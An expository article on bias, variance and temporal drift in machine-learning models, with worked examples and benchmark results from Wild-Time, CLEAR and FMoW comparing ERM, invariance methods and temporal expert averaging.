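# Bias and variance of models trained on successive time periods and tested on later data

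## Training on the past and testing on the future

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure fits to examples. The examples come from the past, but people use the finished model on data that arrive later. If the world changes in between, the model can make errors that no test on data from its own period would have revealed. Researchers call such change temporal drift. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of drifting data, cites the well-known case of a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008 but estimated twice the true number of cases in 2013.

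Drift makes a model systematically wrong about the later period. This systematic part of the error is called bias. Error also comes from chance, because the same procedure would have produced a somewhat different model if the training sample had contained other examples or the training had started from other random numbers. The scatter among these possible models is called variance. Reducing bias or variance often increases the other. For example, including ten-year-old data can reduce variance but bias predictions towards outdated conditions. Someone with a separate model for each past year can use the newest, average several, extrapolate their trend beyond the newest, or train a new model that is simpler or uses a longer history. The best option depends on how quickly and how regularly conditions change.

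### The set-up

Cut history into periods, slices of time whose data one treats as draws from a single distribution. Number them 1 to $S$, oldest to newest, and write $p_1, \dots, p_S$ for their distributions. Each $p_t$ covers inputs $x$ and labels $y$ jointly, so it records both what the inputs look like and which labels go with them. Training ends at period $S$ with some parameters $\theta$, and from then on the model stays as it is. Its error at a later period $f > S$ is

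$$\mathcal{E}_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_f}\big[\ell(g(x;\theta),\,y)\big],$$

where $g(x;\theta)$ is the model's prediction and $\ell$ is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Apart from the choice of letters, this is how Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, define the goal. No example from period $f$ enters the training, and nobody retrains the model after period $S$.

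*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) gives a practical reason for the ban on retraining, which is that large models are too expensive to update often. In the paper, a news-summarisation model trained once, in January 2012, had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) about 30% higher on later months than a model with more recent training data. Trying to do well on later periods under these rules is called temporal domain generalisation. Ordinary domain generalisation also aims at an unseen distribution, but its sources have no order.

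Researchers differ on how far ahead $f$ may lie. *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (2022) sets the target at the next period after the training data. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also allows irregular gaps between periods and a target at any future time.

For a model trained on past data to work on later data, something about the past has to carry over. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (2023) explicitly assumes that the same pattern of change leads from each period to the next. Its counterexample is tomorrow's stock market, where the environment may vary arbitrarily and there is no pattern to capture.

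Researchers divide the data into periods for convenience. Yao and colleagues do not require neighbouring periods to differ, and Yu and colleagues warn that data within one period may not share a single distribution. One paper divides a collection of school portraits into 84 single years, while another divides the same collection into 21 four-year blocks. Longer periods contain more examples but hide any drift within them.

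### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

A joint distribution factors into two pieces, $p_t(x,y) = p_t(x)\,p_t(y \mid x)$, and either can move. Input shift is a change in $p_t(x)$, the mix of inputs. Concept shift is a change in $p_t(y \mid x)$, the relation between inputs and labels. (Liu and colleagues use the names "diversity shift" and "correlation shift".)

School portraits give an example of input shift. Over the decades, hairstyles changed, glasses went in and out of fashion, and pupils began to smile for the camera. If a model is trained on portraits from the 1930s to tell boys from girls, later portraits will show faces unlike any in its training data, though the question and its answers remain the same. Research paper titles give an example of concept shift, where the right label for the same words changes. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" was at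 first a popular keyword in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning.

Input shift and concept shift call for different remedies. Under pure input shift, one function can be correct in every period, and errors arise where the old data are sparse, so a wider range of old examples may well help. Under concept shift, no single function of $x$ is correct in every period. Suppose that 70% of the titles with a certain phrase belonged to security in an early period and 30% do now. A model that learned the early rule perfectly will label all such titles "security" and now be right 30% of the time, and training it on more early titles will only reinforce that answer.

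Real data usually contain both kinds of shift. In a small grey yearbook portrait, long hair is a clue that the student is a girl, but it became less reliable when boys started growing their hair long. So even the yearbook example probably contains some concept shift, and we cannot tell how much from the fall in accuracy alone.

### Bias, variance and noise

For squared error the two kinds of mistake separate exactly. Take one input $x$ from the later period $f$. Its label is $y = m_f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $m_f(x)$ is the average label of such inputs in that period and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_f^2(x)$. Let $l$ stand for everything random about the training, $g_l(x)$ for the resulting prediction, and $\bar g(x)$ for its average over $l$. Then

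$$y - g_l(x) = \big[y - m_f(x)\big] + \big[m_f(x) - \bar g(x)\big] + \big[\bar g(x) - g_l(x)\big].$$

Now square both sides and take the average. The middle bracket is a constant. The outer two each average to zero, and they vary independently of one another, because the later label's noise played no part in the training. Every cross product therefore vanishes, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - g_l(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(m_f(x) - \bar g(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_l\big[(g_l(x) - \bar g(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma_f^2(x)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

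A further average over inputs from $p_f$ gives the expected error for the whole period.

In a hypothetical example, a model trained on past rents predicts the rent of a certain kind of flat. Such flats now rent for 1,200 euros on average, with a standard deviation of 80 between flats. Across repeated trainings, the model's predictions average 1,100, which was the correct average when the data were collected, and have a standard deviation of 50. The expected squared error is $100^2 + 50^2 + 80^2 = 18{,}900$. In the model's own period it would have been 8,900, because the bias was zero. If four times as much old data cuts the variance of the predictions to a quarter, the later error falls to 17,025, about 10% lower, but no amount of old data reduces the 10,000 due to bias.

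The average over $l$ covers the sample of training examples, the random seed that sets the initial parameters, and the order of the examples in training. The path from $p_1$ to $p_f$ happened only once and is held fixed, so the effect of an unusual decade counts as bias, even if that decade seems accidental.

Most experiments measure only part of the variance, because they repeat the training with a few seeds on one pool of data. Even that part can be large. With ordinary training on the portraits, Yao and colleagues found a standard deviation in accuracy across three seeds of 1.4 percentage points within the training years and 6.2 points on later years. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, but the gap suggests that runs with similar accuracy on past data can differ considerably in accuracy on later data.

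The noise term is the same for every model, so it cannot change which of two models has the lower expected error. Liu and colleagues drop it by assuming that the input determines the label exactly. In a finite test set, however, heavy noise can hide a real difference in expected error.

The decomposition of error into a sum of bias and variance does not hold for classification accuracy. If six of ten training runs label a photograph correctly, making all ten agree with the majority lowers the error rate on that photograph from 40% to zero. If only four are right, the same step raises it from 60% to 100%. Reducing variance therefore raises accuracy on examples that most runs label correctly and lowers it on those that most get wrong. The decomposition does hold for the Brier score, a squared penalty on predicted probabilities. Liu and colleagues, for example, derive their theory for squared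 error but report their results as accuracy, so the theory is only a guide to those results.

### The recurring test sets

The same few collections turn up again and again in this research. The first four in the table come from the Wild-Time benchmark.

| Test set | Task | Span | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Gender of a pupil from a US high-school portrait | 1930–2013 | 37,189 |
| FMoW (Functional Map of the World) | Land or building use from a satellite image, 62 classes | 2002–2017 | 141,696 |
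| HuffPost | News category from a headline, 11 classes | 2012–2018 | 63,907 |
| arXiv | Subject category from a preprint's title, 172 classes | 2007–2022 | 2,057,952 |
| Rotated MNIST | Handwritten digit, 10 classes | 9 rotations, 0° to 80° | 70,000 |
| CLEAR | Subject of a Flickr photograph, 10 classes plus background | 2004–2014 | 33,000 |

Wild-Time also includes hospital records, used to predict readmission and death. Yao and colleagues chose data that changes naturally and gradually, in ways that visibly harm performance. The baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is ordinary training on the pooled data with no special treatment of periods. Its accuracy fell from 98.0% within the training years to 79.5% on later years for Yearbook, from 79.4% to 70.4% for HuffPost, from 53.8% to 45.9% for arXiv and from 58.1% to 54.1% for FMoW.

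These drops tend to be high by design. Yao and colleagues tried a range of dates for dividing training from testing, with 40% to 80% of the timeline used for training, and kept the one with the largest gap. The figures show how much drift can hurt a model's performance, and a typical deployment may well suffer less.

The pattern of drift also differs between datasets. On FMoW, accuracy falls as the gap between the training and test years grows. On Yearbook, accuracy rises and falls over time, and models trained on the earlier decades do better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because some fashions came back.

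Rotated MNIST simulates time by rotating a standard collection of handwritten digits in steps of 10° and treating each angle as a period. Rotating a digit doesn't change its label, so the shift is almost entirely in the inputs. The shift also happens at a constant rate, which makes this about the easiest possible case for a method that extrapolates a trend.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic test in *The CLEAR Benchmark*. They sorted Flickr uploads by date, divided them into equal-sized periods, and labelled 3,300 images in each of ten periods. They chose subjects that change over time, such as computers, cameras and cosplay. A model trained on the first labelled period scored 90% on images from that period and 82% on images from the tenth. A larger version, CLEAR-100, has 100 classes and 100,000 photographs.

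### Measuring accuracy on later periods

Write $R_t$ for a model's accuracy on period $t$, and suppose the data include $F$ periods after the last training period $S$. Papers in this field mostly report

$$\text{Next} = R_{S+1}, \qquad \text{Avg} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{t=S+1}^{S+F} R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_{S < t \le S+F} R_t .$$

Accuracy in the next period suits a model that its owner will replace soon. Average accuracy across the test periods suits a model that has to last, and the lowest accuracy in any period matters where a single bad year would do serious harm. This minimum needs careful interpretation because it tends to come from periods with few examples and unlucky samples, and adding test periods can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

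Liu and colleagues trained on Rotated MNIST images from 0° to 50° and tested on the three remaining angles. ERM scored 98.2% on the next period, 92.1% on average and 83.9% on the worst period, which implies about 94% on the other one. On CLEAR, ERM trained on the first five periods, using the ten classes without the background, scored 80.8%, 81.2% and 80.8% on the same three measures. Accuracy on CLEAR hardly falls over the five later periods, so a method that does better there probably gains from something other than forecasting the drift well.

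A single split also tests a method on a single stretch of history. The alternative is to roll forward: train on data up to period 1 and test on period 2, then train up to period 2 and test on period 3, and so on. With $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on period $j$ of the model trained up to period $i$, and $N$ periods in all, Lin and colleagues define next-period accuracy as

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} R_{i,i+1}.$$

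The streaming version of Wild-Time looks further ahead at each step, ten years for Yearbook and three for HuffPost.

Lin and colleagues proposed the rolling test because the usual test, on held-out examples from the training period, overstates how well a model will do on later data. In one of their set-ups, accuracy was 91.6% on the current period and 90.5% on the next. The rolling test also requires no held-out data, since each new period is used first for testing and then for training. When the same method was trained on all of each period instead of 70%, its accuracy on the next period was 91.1%. The larger sample most likely reduced variance, since the drift between the periods was the same as before.

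Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Yao and colleagues trained with ERM on Yearbook portraits up to 1970 and got 79.5% on the following 43 years. Liu and colleagues also used ERM, but they trained on portraits up to 1993 and got 88.5% on the remaining 20 years.

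## Why models from different periods have different bias and variance

Bias and variance are easy to work out by hand when the model is a single number. Suppose the average waiting time at a clinic rises by $v$ minutes per period. In each of periods 1 to 5, a clerk times 100 visits and takes the mean. Individual waits have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, so each of the five means has a variance of $20^2/100 = 4$. The clinic wants to predict the average wait in period 6.

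Each estimate is in effect a model trained on one period. All five have the same variance, but the estimate from period $i$ is on average $v(6-i)$ minutes too low, so older estimates have more bias. The clinic can use the newest estimate, average several, or fit a straight line to all five and extend it.

### A mean that moves

All of these predictions are weighted sums of the five estimates. If the estimate from period $i$ has weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the expected squared error is

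$$v^2\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i(6-i)\Big)^2 + 4\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i^2 .$$

The first term, the squared bias, depends on the speed of the drift and on the average age of the estimates, counted back from period 6. The second term, the variance, has no cross terms because the five samples contain different visits, so their errors are independent. The comparison leaves out the noise in predicting a single patient's wait because it would add 400 to every score.

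When $v = 1$, the newest estimate is one period old and has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, for a total of 5. The mean of the last two estimates has an average age of 1.5, which raises the squared bias to 2.25, but averaging halves the variance to 2, for a total of 4.25. Including a third period raises the squared bias to 4 and lowers the variance only to 1.33, so the total rises to 5.33.

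For the straight line, ordinary least squares gives the five estimates weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, from oldest to newest. The negative weights bring the average age down to zero, so the line has no bias at any speed, as long as the trend continues. But the squared weights add up to 1.1, so the variance is 4.4, higher than that of the newest estimate alone.

| Prediction for period 6 | Squared bias | Variance | Error, $v=0.25$ | Error, $v=1$ | Error, $v=2$ |
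|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest period only | $v^2$ | 4 | 4.06 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean of last two | $2.25v^2$ | 2 | 2.14 | 4.25 | 11 |
| Mean of last three | $4v^2$ | 1.33 | 1.58 | 5.33 | 17.33 |
| Mean of last four | $6.25v^2$ | 1 | 1.39 | 7.25 | 26 |
| Mean of all five | $9v^2$ | 0.8 | 1.36 | 9.8 | 36.8 |
| Oldest period only | $25v^2$ | 4 | 5.56 | 29 | 104 |
| Fitted line, extended | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

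When the drift is slow ($v = 0.25$), old data are nearly as good as new, and the mean of all five estimates has the lowest error, 1.36. The fitted line has a larger error than even the newest estimate, because the bias it removes is tiny. When the drift is fast ($v = 2$), the line has the lowest error, 4.4, compared with 8 for the newest estimate and 36.8 for the mean of all five.

The mean of all five estimates is best at speeds up to about 0.27 minutes per period. At higher speeds, the best number of periods to average falls to four, three and then two, and above about 1.03 the line is best. The newest estimate alone is never best here, because it beats the mean of the last two only above 1.26, where the line beats both.

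Whether a change counts as fast depends on the sampling error. If the clerk timed 400 visits per period, every variance would fall to a quarter. At $v = 1$, the newest estimate would then score 2, the mean of the last two 2.75, and the line 1.1. With more data per period, including old periods removes less variance but adds as much bias as before.

*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) explains that the same trade-off applies when choosing a training window for more complicated models. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) describes it for forecasts of financial returns.

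### Three changes to the example

If the clerk has time for only 25 visits in period 5, the estimate from that period has a variance of 16. At $v = 1$ its error is $1 + 16 = 17$, while the error of the estimate from period 4 is $4 + 4 = 8$, so the older model is better. The new visits are still useful, because the mean of all 125 visits from periods 4 and 5 has an error of only 6.44. The fitted line's error rises from 4.4 to 12.08 because the line gives the newest estimate a weight of 0.8. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) bounds the error of averages over periods of unequal size. The bound adds the largest difference between the target mean and any mean in the window to a sampling error that shrinks as the window includes more examples.

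If period 5 has its 100 visits again but the target moves to period 8, the best window at $v = 1$ shrinks from two periods to one. The newest estimate scores $9 + 4 = 13$, and the mean of the last two scores $12.25 + 2 = 14.25$. Averaging two periods lowers the variance by 2 wherever the target is, but it adds 1.25 to the squared bias when the target is one period ahead and 3.25 when it is three periods ahead. The line is still unbiased and beats both averages, but its variance rises to 10.8 because an error in its slope affects the prediction more when the target is further away.

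The trend may also stop. Suppose waits rise by 2 minutes per period up to period 5 and then stay level. The line now predicts 2 minutes too much on average, and its error is $4 + 4.4 = 8.4$. The newest estimate has no bias and an error of 4, and the mean of the last two does best, with an error of $1 + 2 = 3$. The line's error is more than twice that of the newest estimate, whereas it would have been little more than half if the trend had continued. The clinic's records for periods 1 to 5 look the same in both cases, so the clinic cannot use them to tell which case to expect.

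### Distance to the future and direction of drift

In the clinic, squared bias grows with the square of the distance to the target because waits rise steadily, but real data are less regular. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained 21 kinds of image model on the Yearbook portraits. For each year, they trained on all portraits up to that year and tested the model on every year separately. Their convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, classified about 90% of portraits correctly in the last training year. Accuracy fell as the gap to the test year grew, until every model was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

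Part of this fall probably comes from small samples. A gap of 90 years is only possible for a model whose training data end by 1923, and the collection has few portraits from that time. Models trained only on 1905 averaged between 44.7% and 50.7% on later years, so they had hardly learned the task. At the longest gaps, the curve therefore reflects both the bias from old data and the variance from small samples.

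Variance can also grow with the time between the training and test data. The clinic's estimate has the same variance whichever period it is used for, but a neural network's training data do little to constrain its predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This may be why, in the Yearbook runs by Yao and colleagues, accuracy varied much more between seeds on later years. Their later test set has 21,439 portraits, so random selection of portraits alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points, far less than they found.

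A model's accuracy on later data depends on whether the data becomes easier or harder to classify, as well as on how much it changes. The largest convolutional network in Holzinger and Colletti's study, when trained on portraits up to 1944, classified 97.1% of the 1944 portraits correctly and an average of 80.2% in later years. When trained on portraits up to 1978, it classified 85.9% of the 1978 portraits correctly and 91.4% in later years. Portraits from the late 1970s were apparently harder to classify than those that followed, perhaps because more boys had long hair.

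If a trend reverses, an older model can have less bias than a newer one. If the clinic's average wait rises by 2 minutes per period to 10 minutes in period 5, then falls back to 8, the newest estimate has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, for a total error of 8. The estimate from period 4 has no bias, so its error is 4. The mean of the last three estimates is also unbiased, and its error is 1.33.

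Some datasets have no single direction of drift. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) contrasts Yearbook, whose inputs change smoothly, with the satellite image dataset FMoW, where changes over time mix with differences between places. A model trained on one year of FMoW may be biased partly because of where that year's pictures were taken.

### Sample size and label noise

The number of training images in FMoW also varies widely by year. The split that Liu and colleagues use has 24,704 training images from 2012, but only 3,465 from 2013 and 5,572 from 2014, the last training year. With 62 classes, that is an average of about 398 images per class in 2012, 56 in 2013 and 90 in 2014.

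A rough calculation for the clinic shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that variance is inversely proportional to the number of images, that it is 4 for 2012, and that the mean moves by 1 per year. The variance is then 28.5 for 2013 and 17.7 for 2014. On a target in 2015, squared bias plus variance is 18.7 for the 2014 model, 32.5 for the 2013 model and 13 for the 2012 model. The 2012 model is the best single model, and it remains better than the 2014 model until the drift reaches about 1.3 per year. Pooling the images from all three years gives 9.5. A neural network's variance need not follow this rule, but the example shows that the newest model can do worse than an older one even when the drift is steady.

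The sudden drop in 2013 comes from how Yao and colleagues put the dataset together. They adapted it from *WILDS* (2020), an earlier benchmark of distribution shifts. They took the years up to 2012 from its training portion and the later years from its validation and test portions, which show different locations. The training data for the 2012 and 2013 models therefore differ in date, sample size and location.

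One experiment in *WILDS* compares a model trained on images from 2002–2013 with one trained on the same number of images, half of them from 2013–2018. The model with the newer images was more accurate on later years, so the date of the data matters even when the amount is fixed. The gain was much larger in the worst region, which suggests that part of the improvement came from better geographic coverage.

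Other collections are also uneven, but the newest period does not always have less data. The arXiv training set falls from 206,244 titles in 2009 to 50,665 in 2010, but it has 193,979 in 2015, the last training year, so the newest arXiv model has plenty of data.

Liu and colleagues assume in their theory that models from all periods have equal variance. They consider this reasonable when the models share an architecture and a training procedure, but sharing these does not make up for a sevenfold difference in sample size. Their models start from one trained on all periods, which probably narrows the gap in variance.

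Label noise increases variance, much as a small sample does. If individual waits at the clinic had a standard deviation of 40 minutes instead of 20, the clerk would need 400 visits to get the same variance. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) replaced a share of the training labels for image classifiers with random classes, and found that the models' variance increased with that share. A period with careless labelling can therefore produce a high-variance model even if it has many examples.

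Consistent labelling mistakes count as bias. If the annotators of one year labelled every car park as a shopping mall, every model trained on that year's data would learn the same mistake, however many images it had.

### The training set-up

Models trained on the same period can still differ in bias and variance, for example because they were trained for different lengths of time. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much networks differ between runs in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole distribution rather than on one test set. After four passes through the training data, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 percentage points. Networks trained to convergence differed very little in true accuracy, and most of the variation in their test scores came from the limited size of the test set.

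The variance term of a fully trained network can still be well above zero, because two networks can both be 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different examples. The result also concerns new data from the training distribution, and the Yearbook runs show that accuracy can vary much more on later data.

A model's bias and variance also depend on where its training starts. Madaan and colleagues start each period's model from the parameters of the previous period's model, so older data still has some influence on the newest one. The clinic could do something similar by starting with its first estimate and moving the prediction halfway towards each new sample mean. At $v = 1$, this prediction has a squared bias of 3.75 and a variance of 1.34, for a total of 5.10. The newest estimate alone has almost the same total, 5, but its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 4. Adding more old data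 would improve the newest estimate, whose error is mostly variance, but would make the halfway prediction worse.

Architecture also affects how much accuracy a model loses on later data. In Holzinger and Colletti's Yearbook experiments, the largest convolutional network's accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points between the last training year and later years, averaged over all training cutoffs. The smallest multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no built-in assumptions about images, lost only 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models with the best scores at training time are often the least robust later. However, the convolutional network was still far more accurate on later years, at 79.0% against 62.3%. The drop in accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a small drop can mean that the model was already inaccurate.

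### Measuring bias and variance for each period

Accuracy alone cannot show how much of a model's error is bias and how much is variance. To separate them, one has to repeat the training. Choose a training period $i$ and a later test period $f$. Draw $K$ non-overlapping training samples from period $i$, train a model on each with a new random seed, and record every model's prediction $g_{i,k}(x)$ for each of the $n_f$ test examples. With $\bar g_i(x)$ for the mean of the $K$ predictions, the estimated variance is

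$$\hat V_i = \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(g_{i,k}(x)-\bar g_i(x)\big)^2 .$$

Subtracting $\hat V_i$ from the average squared error of the $K$ models leaves the squared bias plus the noise. A classifier predicts a probability for each class, so each squared difference becomes a sum over the classes.

Without the subtraction, the squared error of the mean prediction $\bar g_i$ overstates the squared bias, because the mean of $K$ models still has $1/K$ of their variance. With two repetitions at the clinic, the newest estimate's squared bias of 1 would appear to be 3.

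Separating bias from noise is harder because each input usually has only one label, but comparing training periods doesn't require it. If models from 2012 and 2014 make predictions for the same images from 2015, the noise is the same for both, so any difference between their errors after subtracting variance is a difference in squared bias.

Yang and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They randomly split its 50,000 training images into two halves and trained a model on each. They did this for three different splits, which gave six models. The result applies to models trained on 25,000 images, and a model trained on all 50,000 would probably have less variance. For FMoW's 2013 images, each half would contain only about 1,730. Training on the full set with different seeds avoids reducing the training set but does not measure the variance that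 comes from the choice of examples.

Repeating the measurement with equal samples, for example two sets of 1,700 images from each of 2012, 2013 and 2014, would also help show how much of the difference in variance is due to the amount of data. Any difference that remains must come from something else, such as the date, the places or the quality of the labels.

The training would take little computing time. Liu and colleagues report that ordinary training on all of FMoW's training years takes 2.34 hours on one graphics card. Training on both halves of every year, for three different divisions, uses the same data three times, so it would take about seven hours with the same number of passes.

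Two studies come close to measuring how bias and variance differ between models from different periods. Holzinger and Colletti trained every Yearbook model with five seeds and every text model with three, and tested them on all later periods, but they averaged the scores over seeds and did not separate bias from variance. Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of each period's model on the first test period. Models from earlier periods consistently score lower, which could be due to more bias, more variance or both.

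Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance separately for another kind of shift, testing their CIFAR-10 models on images with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur. Both rose, but most of the additional error was bias. If drift over time has a similar effect, averaging several models from the same period would recover little of the lost accuracy. But variance may contribute more in a dataset like FMoW, where a model for 2013 has 3,465 training images, compared with 25,000 for each CIFAR-10 model.

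## What a time order adds to domain generalisation

Models trained on data from different cities or hospitals also differ in bias and variance, and their owner may want to use them somewhere new. Standard domain generalisation methods are designed for this case and ignore any order among the sources, so their results on dated data help show how useful the time order is.

### Methods that treat all sources alike

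A method is order-blind if renumbering the sources does not change its result. ERM is order-blind because it pools all the data. Three well-known alternatives are also order-blind. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features for which the same classifier is best in every source. Correlation alignment (CORAL) learns features whose means and covariances match across the sources. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) gives more weight to the sources with the largest errors, to minimise the error on the worst one. *Evolving Domain Generalization* (2022) calls models from such methods "isotropic" because they favour no direction away from the sources.

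IRM and CORAL are meant for cases where something is the same in every source and will probably be the same in the target. Suppose a balcony adds 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 euros to the monthly rent in five cities, and we want to predict the premium in a sixth. A model fitted to pooled data, with equal amounts from each city, estimates 60 euros. A model restricted to relations that are the same in every city leaves out balconies, so it estimates zero. If the sixth city resembles the others, 60 is the better guess. But if the premium there could be anything from −100 to 100 euros, the pooled model could be wrong by 160 euros, while the model without balconies is wrong by at most 100.

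Suppose the five figures come from one city in five successive years. The next premium is probably about 120 euros. The model that ignores balconies is then wrong by 120 euros, the pooled model by 60 and the newest year's model by only 20. GroupDRO would do no better than pooling, because the premium with the smallest worst-case error over the five years is also 60. The premium is unstable, but it changes slowly enough for last year's figure to be useful. *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations* (2024) makes a similar criticism of invariance methods, which keep only the features common to all domains.

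### What separates the two settings

Differences in bias and variance cannot distinguish temporal domain generalisation from the standard setting, because models trained on data from different places also differ in both. Five cities, for example, differ from a sixth by unequal amounts in climate, incomes and building styles, and they supply unequal amounts of data. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues note that models from different timestamps may have different biases and variances, and call this a key characteristic that distinguishes the temporal setting from standard domain generalisation.

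The claim may reflect the method that Liu and colleagues build on, diverse weight averaging (DiWA), which averages the parameters of several models with equal weights. DiWA trains all its models on the same pooled sources, so there is little reason to expect one to have less bias than another. The models' biases differ once each model specialises in one source, whether the sources are years or cities.

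Liu and colleagues also assume that one can rank the models by the size of their bias on later data. One can rank any set of models this way once the target data have arrived, so the ranking only helps if one can guess it beforehand. Dates make this possible because the newest source is probably closest to the target.

*Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder* (2022) describes ordinary domain generalisation as assuming that only the inputs change, whereas in evolving domains the relation between inputs and labels can also drift (concept shift). But balcony premiums differ between cities too, so concept shift does not separate the two settings. The paper also assumes an upper limit on the difference between neighbouring periods, which is more useful here. If the distribution moves by at most $\epsilon$ per period, on a distance measure that obeys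 the triangle inequality, then a source $k$ periods before the target is at most $k\epsilon$ away from it. This limit is lowest for the newest source. An older source can still be closer if a trend reverses, but without seeing the target, the newest is the safest guess. A list of cities provides no such limit unless one knows something else about them.

An order also provides a direction in which to extrapolate. Domains can be ordered by variables other than time, such as altitude or patients' age, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators*. However, a target altitude may lie between two known ones, whereas the future always lies beyond the last known period. Zeng and colleagues tested ERM, IRM and two other methods that ignore order on handwritten digits at six angles from 0° to 75°. Accuracy was only a few percentage points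 lower at 0° and 75°, where all the sources are on one side of the target.

Zeng and colleagues also derive a bound on how well one can do by following the order. Take a rule that turns each period's distribution into a forecast of the next one, and measure the error of each forecast by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Choose the rule whose worst forecast error is smallest, and let $\lambda$ be the largest difference between any two of its forecast errors, including the one for the target. If the loss has range $G$, their bound simplifies to

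$$\text{error on the target} \;\le\; \text{error on the forecast} + G\left(\sqrt{\bar d/2} + \sqrt{\lambda/2}\right),$$

where $\bar d$ is the average forecast error over the known steps from one period to the next. With $G = 1$ and both $\bar d$ and $\lambda$ equal to 0.02, the bound allows the target error to be 20 percentage points higher than the error on the forecast, so it is too loose to predict accuracy. But it does separate what one can learn from the past from what one has to assume. One can estimate $\bar d$ from past periods, and it will be large if their order is arbitrary. The value of $\lambda$ depends partly on the step to the target, which nobody can check in advance, and its term does not shrink as the number of past periods grows.

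Madaan and colleagues describe temporal generalisation as a specific instance of classical domain generalisation, with timestamps as ordered domains. This describes the task correctly, because any domain generalisation method can run on dated data by ignoring the dates. A method that uses the dates has an advantage only if past changes help predict the next one. Liu and colleagues accept this, writing that the task reverts to standard domain generalisation when the drift is not smooth.

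### Invariance methods on later periods

Liu and colleagues compared IRM and CORAL with ERM on seven test sets. The table shows the average accuracy on later periods, in per cent.

| Test set | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.5 | 94.5 | 91.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 92.1 | 85.1 | 79.1 |
| FMoW | 59.8 | 54.9 | 51.4 |
| CLEAR | 81.2 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.2 | 56.8 | 60.5 |
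| HuffPost | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| arXiv | 52.4 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Average | 72.7 | 69.2 | 68.1 |

IRM and CORAL both beat ERM on Yearbook but lose to it on the other six test sets, by an average of 5.0 points for IRM and 5.9 for CORAL. ERM seems to do unusually badly on Yearbook, since all nine other methods in the comparison beat it there, including several that are not designed to find stable features.

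On Rotated MNIST, CORAL's accuracy was 5 points below ERM's on the next angle and 21 points below it on the worst angle. This result is more surprising because a digit keeps its label at every angle, so an invariance method has a stable rule to find. Apparently, features that match at angles from 0° to 50° don't necessarily match at 80°.

Yao and colleagues had earlier tested all three methods on the Wild-Time data. On FMoW, GroupDRO scored 43.9%, IRM 45.0% and CORAL 49.4%, compared with 54.1% for ERM. On arXiv, they scored 39.1%, 35.8% and 42.3%, compared with 45.9% for ERM. On HuffPost, all three were within a percentage point of ERM, and on Yearbook, IRM was one point ahead.

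Yao and colleagues adapted the methods to time by using overlapping windows of several periods as the domains, since neighbouring periods may hardly differ. Compared with using single periods, this improved GroupDRO's average score on all six tasks, but IRM's on only two. The methods still ignore the order of the windows, and the overlap reduces the influence of the newest data. With seven periods and windows of three, for example, the middle period is in three windows and the newest is in only one. When they used windows that did not overlap, all three methods improved on FMoW, to between 48.7% and 49.9%, but did worse on most of the other tasks.

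Invariance methods may also have more variance when data are scarce. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiments, training on 30% of each period's data instead of 90%. On Yearbook, ERM's accuracy on later years fell from 79.5% to 77.1%, and CORAL's from 77.5% to 59.7%. Even on held-out portraits from the training years, CORAL's accuracy had a standard deviation of 19.7 points across three seeds, compared with 1.7 for ERM, so some CORAL runs probably failed to learn the task.

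More recent methods are designed to keep the changing features as well as the stable ones. The method in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (2025) first learns features whose causal relation to the label is static, then uses them as an anchor for finding causal features that change over time. In the rent example, such a model could use both the balcony premium and a stable relation, such as that between floor area and rent.

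### Shuffling the source periods

Liu and colleagues tested the value of the order more directly by running their method, Temporal Experts Averaging (TEA), with the source periods in their true order and again with the order shuffled. TEA averages the parameters of temporal experts and gives more weight to those that a forecast places close to the target. The table shows average accuracy on later periods, in per cent.

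| Method | FMoW | Yearbook |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.76 | 88.46 |
| DiWA, order-blind average | 60.77 | 95.36 |
| TEA, shuffled order | 60.85 | 95.47 |
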